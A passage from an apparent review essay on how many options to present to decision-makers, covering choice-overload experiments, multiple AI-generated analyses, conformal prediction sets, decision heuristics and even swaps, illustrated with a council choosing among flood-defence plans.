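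In an online shopping experiment, clicks and purchases were highest when shoppers saw two products and fell when they saw three or four. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports that about two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who never started looking through the products. That fits the idea that people avoid a search they expect to be tiresome or to end in regret, although the experiment did not measure regret directly. The fall was larger for expensive products and on working days, and smaller for clothing.

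This is strong evidence that a third option can reduce sales in that setting, but much weaker evidence that people chose badly. A shopper who ignores a message about headphones may have made a sensible decision. The extra products were similar to one she had already looked at and not bought, so she may have had little reason to want them.

A different kind of test, with 23,165 shoppers at two online retailers, changed how attractive the listed products were. Recommendation systems fill a list with products the shopper is likely to want, which could cause overload because every good option has close rivals. The researcher changed the system to list a few very attractive products first, followed by less attractive ones. This did no detectable harm, and it seemed to work about as well as a list of only attractive products on measures of how people experienced the choice. If close rivals had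 been causing overload, having fewer of them should have helped, but there was no clear sign that it did.

Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, expected to find overload in charitable giving but found signs of the opposite. They gave 2,248 people in the UK £2.50 each to keep or donate, in two rounds of 100 tokens. After choosing a cause, participants saw either five or 40 local charities. Among participants with no preselected charity, those who saw 40 gave about five more tokens per round than those who saw five. The researchers call this *choice deprivation*, meaning that people lose something by having too few options, and acknowledge that they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the data.

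The participants who could give to only one charity are the most relevant to someone who has to approve a single plan. They gave 66.3 tokens when choosing from 40 charities and 62.9 when choosing from five. The one-sided p-value is 0.04, but the researchers had predicted the opposite difference, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The evidence of deprivation is therefore weak for a single choice. Among the people in this group who saw the same number of charities in both rounds, those with 40 were slightly more satisfied but found the choice harder and felt more regret. A larger set can apparently make choosing more unpleasant without making people give less or like the outcome less.

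Yeganloo and colleagues also review other donation studies, which had conflicting results. On an Indonesian platform that showed possible recipients with photographs and detailed stories, people gave most when they saw three, less with eight and least with ten. Another team tried 16 set sizes and found no significant effect on whether people donated.

The best number of options also varies greatly between settings. It was two in Alibaba's messages. In data that Zhang and Xu reanalysed from an online chocolate shop, 611 people chose from a selection of 12 to 72 chocolates, and satisfaction seemed highest with somewhere between 24 and 50. These figures are too far apart to support a general limit.

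### From products to plans

The people in these experiments were mostly choosing food, household goods and charities, so applying this research to a council comparing flood plans is an inference. Still, Chernev's four conditions give some idea of what to expect.

Preference uncertainty is probably high among council members. Few have bought flood defences before, and many won't know until they have to decide how long they would wait to protect another 200 homes. The engineers usually write the list of options, and because they know the subject better, they may be comfortable with one that is too long for the council.

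Scheibehenne and colleagues note that choice overload is unlikely when one option is obviously best, or when few options remain after people rule out the dominated ones. A set of plans drawn only from the Pareto front is almost bound to be complex, because the presenter has already removed the dominated plans and, with them, the easy comparisons.

The difficulty of the task depends partly on the presenter, who can reduce time pressure by giving a council the plans a month before the vote instead of that evening. Plans also tend to have many attributes, and larger sets of pencils and MP3 players reduced satisfaction when the products had many attributes. Council members must also defend their votes in public. In one of the charity experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues review, larger sets made people less likely to choose when they knew they would have to justify the choice.

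The decision goal also suggests overload, since the council has to choose something. But the evidence for this condition is the weakest here, because nearly all the studies of it asked people whether they preferred a small or a large assortment, which doesn't measure how well they coped with either. After Zhang and Xu excluded those studies, only two results were left.

So the benefit of adding options plausibly peaks at a smaller number for a council than for a shopper buying a familiar product. But a council might also cope better with many options, because it has more at stake, can ask its engineers questions, and can't solve a flooding problem by declining to choose.

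The presenter can also try to make choosing easier without removing any plans, most obviously by giving people more time. Sorting the options into groups may help, since Mogilner and colleagues found that a larger set of options lowered satisfaction only when the options weren't categorized. But a lack of categories can't fully explain overload, because most of the studies that found no overload hadn't used categories either. The presenter could instead ask people to decide whether to act before discussing which plan to pick. Gao and Simonson found overload when people picked a product and then decided whether to buy it, but not when they decided to buy first. Their jelly bean experiment had only 43 people in each condition, so this approach is no more than a suggestion worth testing.

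These studies give little reason to cut the flood table from six plans to three. In the 2010 meta-analysis, the small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34, so all six plans would have counted as a small set. The Alibaba experiment used sets of one to four products, but the extra products resembled the first one, whereas the flood plans differ widely. Adding B to a list of A, C and D would give the council only three more figures to read and would help the members whom that list serves worst.

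## How many machine-generated options help

Engineers might need weeks to draw up a seventh flood plan, but an AI system can add one with little effort. The length of the list then depends mainly on how many plans the council can use. Ward objects that some practitioners skip this question and assume that decision support should give people more, better or more novel courses of action than they could come up with themselves. The relevant experiments mostly use data analyses, drone designs, song lists and photographs, so it takes some care to apply their results to long plans.

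### From one option to several

The clearest evidence for showing more than one AI output comes from an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which compared showing people one extreme analysis with showing them several. The 48 participants, all novice analysts, considered questions such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and stated their beliefs before and after seeing the results. The single analysis was always the lowest or highest of nine defensible results, and the larger display contained either three of the nine or all of them.

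The researchers measured reliance with the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{estimate shown} - \text{initial estimate}}.$$

Suppose a council member first thinks a floodwall would protect 500 homes, reads an AI estimate of 900, and settles on 700. She has moved 200 out of a possible 400, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI estimate, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

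Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that seeing several analyses lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by 0.28, with a credible interval from 0.15 to 0.41. The standardised effect size was −0.63, very large by the paper's benchmarks. People's final beliefs were also closer to the median of the nine results. But they spent about 138 seconds longer on the analyses. They also rated the task 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale and the presentation 0.41 points harder to deal with.

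The researchers had chosen questions on which some defensible analyses gave a positive effect and others a negative one. Seeing this disagreement moved people to a more central estimate but, less encouragingly, hardly widened the range of answers they considered plausible.

The size of the benefit also depends on how extreme the single analysis was. The researchers chose an extreme one to test whether people anchor on one result, and one near the median would presumably have left people near the median too. But someone who sees only one AI analysis usually can't tell where it falls among those the system could have run, which is a good reason to show more than one.

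The measure is somewhat unstable because it divides by a very small number when the advice is close to what the person already believed. The main study produced some large outliers, and the researchers removed values below −0.5 and above 1.5, although they had not planned this when they registered the study.

People seldom suggest the missing alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or statistical model. Another ten wanted to change the variables or models but did not say how. A presenter who shows only one analysis therefore may not be able to rely on people to ask about others.

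### From several to many

The same experiment offers early evidence on whether nine analyses are better than three. People who saw nine gave extreme results slightly less weight (by 0.08) than people who saw three, and took about 26 seconds longer. Both differences are much smaller than those between seeing one analysis and seeing several. The researchers describe this as diminishing returns and call a small sample of analyses a promising middle ground.

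That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 24 people saw each number of analyses, the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and the intervals for all seven measures include zero. For the weight of advice, the interval runs from a further fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.10, so going from three to nine might have helped almost as much as going from one to several. The three analyses were also the ones with the lowest, middle and highest results of the nine, so people who saw them knew the full range, which they would not have learned from three random ones.

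*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) tested larger sets with 29 drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students. Each participant chose the best drone for three jobs, from sets of two, eight and 16 AI-generated designs. They made each choice with three kinds of information: interactive 3D pictures, performance figures in a table and a radar chart, or both together. The table gives the share of participants who chose the design the researchers scored as best.

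| Designs shown | Pictures only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

With only the pictures, people did worse than if they had guessed, because all three of the best designs looked odd. One was asymmetrical, and others had propellers above or below the body. Adding pictures to the numbers also lowered accuracy. In the problem with two designs, 155 people chose the better drone from the numbers, but 55 of them switched to the conventional-looking one when they saw the numbers and pictures together. Xu and colleagues point out that this may not be pure prejudice, since a picture can reveal practical problems that their flight simulator doesn't account for.

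The fall from 97% to 41% looks like choice overload, and the researchers suggest that the larger sets may have overwhelmed people. But students faced a different problem at each set size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more designs from the effect of a harder choice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not manipulate set size as a main variable. About half of the students saw the 16 designs before the eight, and the order made no detectable difference, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the result.

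The choices differed in difficulty. In the set of two, the better drone hovered for twice as long, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less, so people only had to notice that it was better on every measure. In the larger sets, the best design depended on how much weight each measure received. The researchers gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so this scoring practically counts lift twice. In the set of 16, it favours a drone that costs $1,584 and lifts 241 kg over one that costs $646 and lifts 66 kg, although the expensive one hovers for only 28 seconds longer. Of the people who saw only numbers, 24% chose the cheaper drone, and the researchers counted them all as wrong.

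Counting dominated choices avoids this problem. On the four scored attributes, one design is dominated in the set of two, two in the set of eight and nine in the set of 16. The published figures imply that people who saw only numbers picked a dominated design 3%, 1% and 17% of the time, compared with 50%, 25% and 56% for random picks. People therefore made no more clear mistakes with eight designs than with two, but noticeably more with 16. The difference may still come from the design problem instead of the set size, and some people may have cared about an attribute outside the four, such as speed.

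Earlier research on ChatGPT seemed to show that people can handle far longer lists. *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments run in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Participants imagined that they had asked for recommendations and then saw a screenshot of the answer. In one experiment, 315 people saw three, 30 or 60 popular songs. Their average intention to buy one rose from 3.32 out of 7 with three songs to 3.83 with 60, and their satisfaction rose too. But they rated the list of 60 at 5.41 on a scale where 4 meant the best number and 7 meant too many.

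The effect of list length depended on who people thought had made the list. When ChatGPT supposedly recommended places to visit in Kyoto, people's intention to visit rose from 4.84 with three places to 5.28 with 70. When the list supposedly came from a well-travelled friend, intention was highest with 20 places and lowest with 70. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues found no difference between 10 and 60 places from ChatGPT, but people liked the longer list less when it came from an online travel agent.

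These experiments measured satisfaction, intentions and how accurate the recommendations seemed. Nobody had to pick the best item, so the results can't show whether people choose well from 60 options. The lists also differed from a set of rival plans, because a tourist can visit several of the 70 places, while a council that approves one floodwall usually rejects the others.

Newer studies have used much shorter lists. In a recommender experiment, *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) showed participants four items, each with an explanation written by a language model. The researchers had started with six, but pilot participants said they felt overwhelmed. This is only pilot feedback, but it is a reminder that six explained recommendations might take longer to read than 60 song titles.

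### Letting uncertainty set the number

A system can also vary the number of options from case to case by offering a *prediction set*, which contains every answer it can't rule out at a chosen level of confidence. For example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a medical system that narrows a diagnosis to disease B or disease D at 95% confidence.

The usual way to build such sets is *conformal prediction*. The designer chooses the *coverage*, which is how often the set should contain the right answer, and the method turns this target into a cutoff. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, use a version that starts with a trained classifier. For a case $x$, the classifier gives each possible answer $y$ a score $\hat f_y(x)$ between 0 and 1. The designer runs it on $m$ past cases with known answers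 and records how far its score for the right answer fell short of 1:

$$s_i = 1 - \hat f_{y_i}(x_i).$$

Next, sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, the cutoff $\hat q_\alpha$ is the one in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The prediction set for a new case is then

$$C_\alpha(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat f_y(x) \le \hat q_\alpha \,\}.$$

Suppose there are 99 past cases and the target is 90%. The cutoff is then the 90th smallest shortfall. If this is 0.85, the set includes every answer that scores at least 0.15. If the classifier scores B at 0.55, D at 0.30, C at 0.10 and A at 0.05 for a patient, the set is B and D. Raising the target to 95% moves the cutoff to the 95th smallest shortfall. If this is 0.92, an answer needs to score only 0.08, so C joins the set. For an easier patient, with B at 0.97, the set is B alone at both targets.

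The coverage target therefore fixes the cutoff, and the classifier's uncertainty about each case determines how many answers pass it. The target applies to the average over many cases like the past ones. At 90% coverage, the set omits the right answer about one time in ten, and a designer who wants fewer misses has to accept longer sets.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared these variable-length sets with fixed-length lists on three labelling tasks. People were more accurate with the variable-length sets, with effect sizes between 0.4 and 0.7, even though the fixed-length lists contained the right answer just as often. The variable-length sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated how uncertain the system was, so either difference could explain the improvement.

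The best length for a set also depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users: an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set contains it, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With two answers in every set and 90% coverage, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. With five answers and 98% coverage, the expert improves to 98%, but the guesser falls to about 20%. Real people are presumably somewhere in between. The simulation suggests that experts can benefit from longer sets, but it doesn't show how real professionals use them.

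Even in theory, it isn't clear how a person should best use a prediction set (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). A set containing B and D, for instance, doesn't show whether the two are equally likely or B is nine times as likely as D.

### When people must choose from the set

A designer also has to decide whether people may choose an answer outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this with 2,751 people who made 194,407 predictions about natural images. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they were encouraged to choose from it but could give another answer. People were more accurate with the strict version, even though it guarantees a mistake whenever the right answer isn't in the set. Apparently, people using the lenient version weren't good enough at judging when to choose an answer outside the set.

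Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended the idea to a series of decisions. They had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the aim is to keep as many tiles as possible from catching fire. An AI agent scores the available actions, and the system rescales these scores from 0 to 1. Apart from a small random adjustment, the player can then choose any action whose score $\tilde q(a)$ is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

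$$\tilde q(a) \ge \max_{a'} \tilde q(a') - \varepsilon.$$

The player can choose any action when the margin is 1, but only the AI's top-ranked action when it is 0. The best margin was about 0.1, with which players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. Most of the improvement over unaided players therefore came from the AI, which was already much better at the game than they were, but the small gain over the AI alone means that people contributed something.

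Straitouri and colleagues' algorithm finds the margin by trying different values in actual games, dropping the ranges that do clearly worse and testing the rest more finely. This is an attractive way to decide how many options to show because it relies on how well people perform instead of on a general rule. But it needs a reliable score and many repetitions, and the researchers had 16,000 plays of what they call a toy game. A council usually makes a decision like the flood vote once, and its members disagree about how to score the result.

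If the presenter applies the same rule to the flood plans, with equal weights and a margin of 0.1, the council sees only A and B. A member who gives homes a weight of 0.6 prefers C, but the system has removed it because it scored the plans with the presenter's weights. This problem could not arise in the wildfire game because everyone had the same goal.

### Labels, pictures and plans

For a council choosing a plan, these experiments give reasonable support for presenting several options instead of one, but little guidance on how many. None of them compared two options with three on the same problem. Nine analyses may be better than three well-chosen ones, or no better. The mistakes people made with 16 drones are a reason to be wary of long lists, but they don't show at what length a list becomes too long.

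Researchers sometimes base the maximum number of options on studies of memory. Xu and colleagues suggest a limit of around seven options for designers, and the sustainable-choice study cites working memory to justify using four. But these limits apply to how many things a person can hold in mind at once, whereas a council member with a table in front of her can look back at it. Memory limits matter more when people hear the options read aloud or have to scroll between them.

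It is more useful to ask what the person has to do with each option. Someone labelling a photograph can read a label in a second, and normally only one label is right, so she loses nothing when wrong labels are removed. A shorter set that still contains the right label should make her task easier. People can also look at 16 pictures of drones quickly, but the results above suggest that they learn little about performance from the pictures, and showing fewer wouldn't solve that.

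Plans take much longer to read than labels. If a council member needs 40 minutes to read a flood plan properly, three plans take two hours and nine take six. A plan that most members reject may also be the best one for somebody else, whereas a wrong label is useless to everyone. Shortening a list of plans therefore saves more time than shortening a list of labels, but it can also remove a valuable option.

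The number of options can also vary with how much detail each one is shown in. The council could read three plans in full and see the others as rows in a table. The three should then cover the range of what is possible, as the lowest, middle and highest analyses did for the people who saw only three.

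## From weighing every attribute to eliminating plans

A weighted sum uses every figure in the flood table. Psychologists call this *compensatory comparison*, because a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. With a longer list, people often switch to an *elimination heuristic*, a shortcut that drops every plan failing a cutoff on one attribute, whatever its other merits. The two methods can lead the same person to different plans.

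### Some common shortcuts

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, compare the weighted sum with several simpler rules. Take again the council member who gives homes a weight of 0.6, and whose best plan is C. The simpler rules often take her somewhere else:

- *Equal weighting* adds up the rescaled values and leaves out her weights. It picks B.
- *Majority* compares two plans at a time and keeps the one that is better on more attributes. It picks A, which is cheaper and faster than every other plan.
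- *Lexicographic choice* takes the plan that is best on the most important attribute, and looks at a second attribute only to break a tie. It picks D.
- *Satisficing*, which Herbert Simon proposed in 1955, takes the plans one at a time and accepts the first that meets every cutoff. If she wants at least 600 homes, at most 60 million and at most four years, she picks B when she reads the list from the top and C when she reads it from the bottom.

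*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) describes the best-known elimination rule. An aspect is a feature that a plan either has or lacks, such as costing at most 40 million, and each aspect has a weight. The person draws one aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and drops every plan that lacks it. She repeats this until one plan remains, ignoring any aspect that all or none of the remaining plans have, because it can't separate them.

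Write $u(\alpha)$ for the weight of aspect $\alpha$, $A$ for the plans still in the running and $A_\alpha$ for those of them that have $\alpha$. The probability of ending up with plan $x$ is then

$$P(x, A) = \frac{\sum_{\alpha \text{ that } x \text{ has}} u(\alpha)\, P(x, A_\alpha)}{\sum_{\beta} u(\beta)},$$

where both sums include only aspects that some but not all of the plans in $A$ have. Suppose a council member has four aspects in mind.

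| Aspect | Weight | Plans that have it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 800 homes | 4 | C, D, E |
| At most 40 million | 3 | A, B, F |
| Finished within four years | 2 | A, B, C, F |
| At least 600 homes | 1 | B, C, D, E |

Four times in ten, she starts with "at least 800 homes". That leaves C, D and E, so B can no longer be chosen, however cheap and quick it is. Only the four-year limit separates the three remaining plans, and it leaves C. Three times in ten, she starts with "at most 40 million". That leaves A, B and F, so C can no longer be chosen, and the 600-home minimum then leaves B. When the other two starting points are included, the overall probability is 57% for C and 43% for B. The same person, with the same priorities, could therefore approve B on one occasion and C on another.

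Payne and colleagues use a version that takes the attributes in order of importance instead of drawing them at random. Both versions eliminate a plan that misses a limit, no matter by how much. A limit of 40 million removes both C, which is 10 million over, and D, which is 40 million over.

### Watching people compare

Researchers can seldom tell from the final choice which rule someone used. A member who picks C may have weighed every attribute or may have applied two cutoffs. Researchers therefore use *process tracing*, which records what people look at while they decide. The early method was an information board, a grid of face-down cards that people turn over to read one figure each. Mouselab, a computer version that Payne and colleagues used, shows a grid of closed boxes and opens the one under the cursor.

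Two signs help to identify the strategy. Someone using a weighted sum needs the same number of figures for every plan, whereas someone eliminating plans reads one or two figures for the early casualties and many more for the survivors. The other sign is the direction of search. Count the moves from one figure to another within the same plan, $n_{\text{plan}}$, and the moves between plans within the same attribute, $n_{\text{attribute}}$, and calculate

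$$\frac{n_{\text{plan}} - n_{\text{attribute}}}{n_{\text{plan}} + n_{\text{attribute}}}.$$

A member scores +1 for reading all three figures for B and then all three for C, and −1 for reading down the cost column and then down the homes column.

In John Payne's 1976 experiment, people chose apartments from sets that varied in the number of options and the number of attributes. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982), a review of this research, reports that people tended to weigh attributes against each other when they had two options and to use elimination rules when they had several. Seventeen of the 18 participants made this change, compared with 14 of 25 in a later study by Payne and Braunstein.

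In the apartment study, however, Payne found no sign that adding attributes changed the underlying strategy. Richard Olshavsky got the same result in 1979, although his participants became more selective about which attributes they examined. Older studies that Payne reviews found that extra information made people more confident, but also made their responses more variable and their choices worse.

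So people mainly respond to a longer list by dropping plans and to a wider table by skipping columns. Skipped columns are harder for a presenter to notice, because a member who ignores the "years to finish" column may still appear to be weighing the plans carefully.

A person can read attribute by attribute and still make tradeoffs, for example by noting that C protects 200 more homes than B and asking whether this is worth another 15 million. J. Edward Russo and Barbara Dosher tracked eye movements and found that people often compared two options attribute by attribute. A low score on the index is therefore weak evidence of elimination unless people also stop looking at some of the plans.

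The opposite mistake is to assume that people weigh every attribute because a weighted formula predicts their choices. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, fitted such a formula to apartment choices from sets of different sizes. People used the attributes differently depending on the size of the set, much as theory predicted, but the expected drop in the formula's accuracy did not appear. An AI system could likewise learn weights that predict a council member's votes well and still be wrong about how she decides.

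### Effort against accuracy

Payne and colleagues explain these changes as a compromise between making a good choice and saving effort. They measure the effort each rule takes by counting its elementary operations, such as reading a figure, comparing two figures, multiplying, adding or eliminating an option. Lexicographic choice saves much more effort over the weighted sum when the table is large. With two options and two attributes, the weighted sum takes 28 operations on average and lexicographic choice about 21. With eight of each, the weighted sum takes 400 and lexicographic choice about 173.

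Their measure of accuracy shows how much of the possible improvement over a random pick a rule achieves:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{S(\text{chosen}) - S(\text{random})}{S(\text{best}) - S(\text{random})}.$$

For the member who gives homes a weight of 0.6, a flood plan picked at random is worth 0.54 on average, and C is worth 0.68. If a shortcut leads her to B, which is worth 0.61, the shortcut's relative accuracy is about 0.49.

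They then ran ten rules on thousands of randomly generated problems with two, five or eight options and as many attributes. The weights were similar in some problems and differed widely in others, and only some problems could include dominated options. These are the results for six of the rules without time pressure.

| Rule | Similar weights, dominated options possible | Unequal weights, dominated options possible | Similar weights, none dominated | Unequal weights, none dominated | Operations |
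|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 160 |
| Equal weighting | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 85 |
| Lexicographic | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 60 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 82–88 |
| Elimination to three options, then weighted sum | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 102–106 |
| Satisficing | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 49–61 |

No shortcut works well in every situation. When one attribute matters far more than the rest, picking the best option on that attribute is 90% as good as weighing everything, for about 40% of the effort. When the weights are similar and some options are dominated, adding up each option's values without weighting them does nearly as well as weighing everything.

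Time pressure can reverse the ranking of these rules. When Payne and colleagues stopped every rule after 50 operations, the weighted sum's accuracy fell to between 0.12 and 0.28, because it evaluated the first few options thoroughly and never reached the others. Elimination by aspects still scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A council that gets the plans an hour before the vote may do better with a few cutoffs than with a scoring exercise it can't finish.

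Payne and colleagues also tested whether people adapt as the simulation suggests. Sixteen students each made 40 choices among sets of four gambles. Every gamble in a set had the same four probabilities, which therefore acted like attribute weights. When the probabilities were very unequal, people searched more by attribute, and the index fell from −0.12 to −0.37. The rules take just as much effort with unequal weights as with similar ones, so people seem to have changed their approach because a different shortcut had become accurate.

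The evidence on time pressure is less convincing. With 15 seconds to choose, people opened 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent less time on each. But the index moved only from −0.22 to −0.28, a change just short of statistical significance, and it hardly moved in a second experiment with a 25-second limit. The time limit lowered accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33 in the first half of the 15-second experiment but not in the second half. People apparently needed practice, which a council voting once on a flood plan doesn't get.

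### When a shortcut is a mistake

A shortcut can be rational even if it is less accurate. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) treat the weighted sum as the natural benchmark because it is the most accurate of the common rules and takes the most effort. We can also judge a rule by how well it uses limited attention, subtracting the effort from the value of the choice. In the simulation, switching from the weighted sum to lexicographic choice saves 100 operations. It lowers accuracy by 0.10 when the weights are unequal, but by about 0.33 when they are similar. Giving up a third of the possible improvement to save a minute's thought may be reasonable for a minor choice such as a sandwich, but it is hard to justify for a decision as serious as a floodwall.

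Shortcuts can also work better when features often occur together. In a review of how consumers narrow down products, Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) point out that cars with large engines tend to be fast and have sporty suspensions. A buyer who wants all three features can screen on one and ignore the others.

On a Pareto front, strengths come with weaknesses instead, so anyone who screens out expensive plans also unknowingly screens out plans that protect more homes. This helps explain why the rules scored low in the simulation when there were no dominated options. Equal weighting fell from 0.89 to 0.41 when the weights were similar, and satisficing did barely better than chance. These low scores don't justify putting E back in the table, because the measure compares each rule with a random pick from the same set, and a random pick improves when the bad plans are removed. But a council that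 sees only undominated plans can't expect a quick method to find its favourite.

The simulation defines the best option as the one with the highest weighted sum, so no rule can beat weighing. This understates the value of shortcuts when a limit is fixed, because if the council has only 30 million, it is correct to drop every plan that costs more. In another respect the simulation overstates their value, because Payne and colleagues chose cutoffs that worked well across all their problems, whereas people often pick a round number before they know what it excludes.

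Some shortcuts also produce circular preferences. Suppose a member cares most about how many homes a plan protects but treats a difference of 200 or fewer as a tie, which she breaks by choosing the cheaper plan. She prefers B to C because they tie on homes and B is cheaper, and she prefers C to D for the same reason. But D protects 300 more homes than B, so she prefers D to B. The chair can get any of the three plans approved, without changing any figures, by choosing which pair she compares first. If she compares B with C and then the winner with D, she ends up with D. Starting with C and D leads her to B, and starting with B and D leads her to C.

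A more practical weakness, which Payne describes, is that elimination picks a winner without necessarily ranking the other plans. If the council chooses B and the landowner then refuses to sell, the council may have to start again. If it had scored the plans, it could turn to its second choice.

### What the display can do

A presenter greatly influences which method people use. In a study by James Bettman and Pradeep Kakkar that Payne reviews, people gathered information in whatever way the display made easy. A separate page for each flood plan therefore encourages the council to consider one plan at a time, and a table makes it easier to compare costs. Russo found that supermarket shoppers used unit prices more when the prices appeared together in a single organised list. Paul Slovic attributes such effects to people's tendency to use only the information they can see, in the form in which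 they see it. If the cost of each additional home matters, the presenter should print it instead of expecting members to calculate it.

How people are asked to evaluate options also matters. Payne reports that people compare options by attribute more when choosing between them than when rating each one. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, people often chose one gamble but bid more money for the other. The council may therefore favor a different plan when asked to score each one out of 100 than when asked to pick one.

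A two-stage process can combine the advantages of both methods. In the simulation, eliminating options until three or fewer remained and then weighing the remaining ones scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and took about two-thirds of the effort of weighing everything. The first cutoffs should be loose, and the presenter should report near misses, such as "C costs 10 million more than your limit and protects 200 more homes than B." Charts with filters can do the same interactively.

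Removing attributes also makes weighing easier, provided the removal doesn't hide a tradeoff. The presenter can safely drop an attribute on which all the plans are equal, or combine construction and maintenance costs into one lifetime cost. Dropping the number of years to finish because the table looks crowded would favour D.

*Swing weighting* sets the weights by having the member compare the differences between actual plans. She imagines a plan with the worst value on every attribute: 80 million, 400 homes and six years. She says which single improvement to the best value she would want first, and gives it 100 points. Suppose she picks the increase from 400 homes to 1,000. She then gives 40 points to cutting the cost from 80 million to 20 million, and 20 to finishing in one year instead of six. Dividing by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and C scores highest with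 0.70. The presenter can also tell her that these weights imply a home is worth 250,000 and a year saved is worth 6 million, and ask whether she accepts that.

### Even swaps

*Even swaps* (1998), by John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, describes a method that needs no weights. The decision-maker changes one attribute of a plan, says what change in another attribute would exactly make up for it, and repeats this until one plan dominates the other. Here is how it might go for plans B and C.

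| | Cost (millions) | Homes | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 35 | 700 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 900 | 4 |
| C, if it took two years | 58 | 900 | 2 |
| B, if it protected 900 homes | 60 | 900 | 2 |

The member first says she would pay 8 million more for C if it took two years instead of four. She is therefore indifferent between the real C and an imaginary one that costs 58 million and takes two years. Both plans now take two years, so she can ignore time. Next, she says she would pay 25 million more for B if it protected 900 homes instead of 700. This imaginary B costs 60 million, and the imaginary C matches it on everything else for 58 million, so she should choose C. If she valued the extra 200 homes at less than 23 million, she should choose B instead.

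The method also works with more plans. Hilton's (2022) course slides, *Making Decisions*, go through an example by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa in which a consultant compares five offices on five objectives. He first removes two offices, one that is worse than a rival on nearly every objective and one that is never better. He then makes four swaps to choose among the other three. For instance, he treats five more minutes of commuting as equivalent to access to another 8% of his customers. Hilton advises making the easiest swaps first and considering the size of the change, not the general importance of the objective, because a trivial gain in safety may not be worth much money even if safety matters more than money overall.

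Sometimes the question has no answer, because a member cares so much about homes that no delay within the range of the table would cancel out 200 more of them. Bhattacharjya and Kephart, in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, prove that she can then answer the reverse question, provided a plan's value to her is the sum of the values she puts on its attributes. She can say how many extra homes would make up for delaying B from two years to four. They also built a system that estimates a person's priorities from her answers and uses the estimates to choose the next question. In computer experiments, this reduced the number and complexity of the questions, but simulated users, unlike real ones, don't get tired or contradict themselves.

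With real users, the order of the swaps can affect the result. *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) found in an experiment that different paths led to systematically different outcomes. The flood plans show how this could happen. The member would pay 8 million to speed C up by two years, but she might want 12 million off the price of B before she would accept a two-year delay. If she starts by delaying B, the imaginary version of B costs 23 million, which is 27 million less than C. The 200 extra homes are worth only 25 million to her, so this time she chooses B. A presenter can check for this by taking her through the swaps in both directions. If the answers differ, the presenter can tell her that her judgements don't settle the choice between B and C.

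## Hard tradeoffs, reasons and postponed decisions

A council member whose answers don't settle the choice between B and C still has to vote. She might look for an argument that favours one plan, or vote to wait. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) explains both responses by proposing that people facing a hard choice often look for reasons that would justify one option, to themselves and to others, instead of giving every option a value and picking the highest. When there are good reasons on both sides, they may search for more options or keep what they have.

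In an experiment that Paul Slovic published in 1975, participants adjusted pairs of options, such as gift packages of cash and coupons, until they found both equally attractive. When they chose between the two a week later, 88% took the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important. If only value mattered, the options should have been equally popular. Similarly, a member who is indifferent between B and C but thinks homes matter most will probably choose C, because "it protects more homes" is easy to defend in public.

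Shafir and colleagues admit that explanations of this kind are vague. Almost anything can count as a reason after the event, and people don't always know their real reasons. But the theory predicts that adding a good option can make people less likely to choose anything, which a theory based only on value doesn't predict.

### One good option or two

In a 1992 study, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine a one-day sale of CD players. The students could buy a player or wait until they learned more.

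| Players on sale | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
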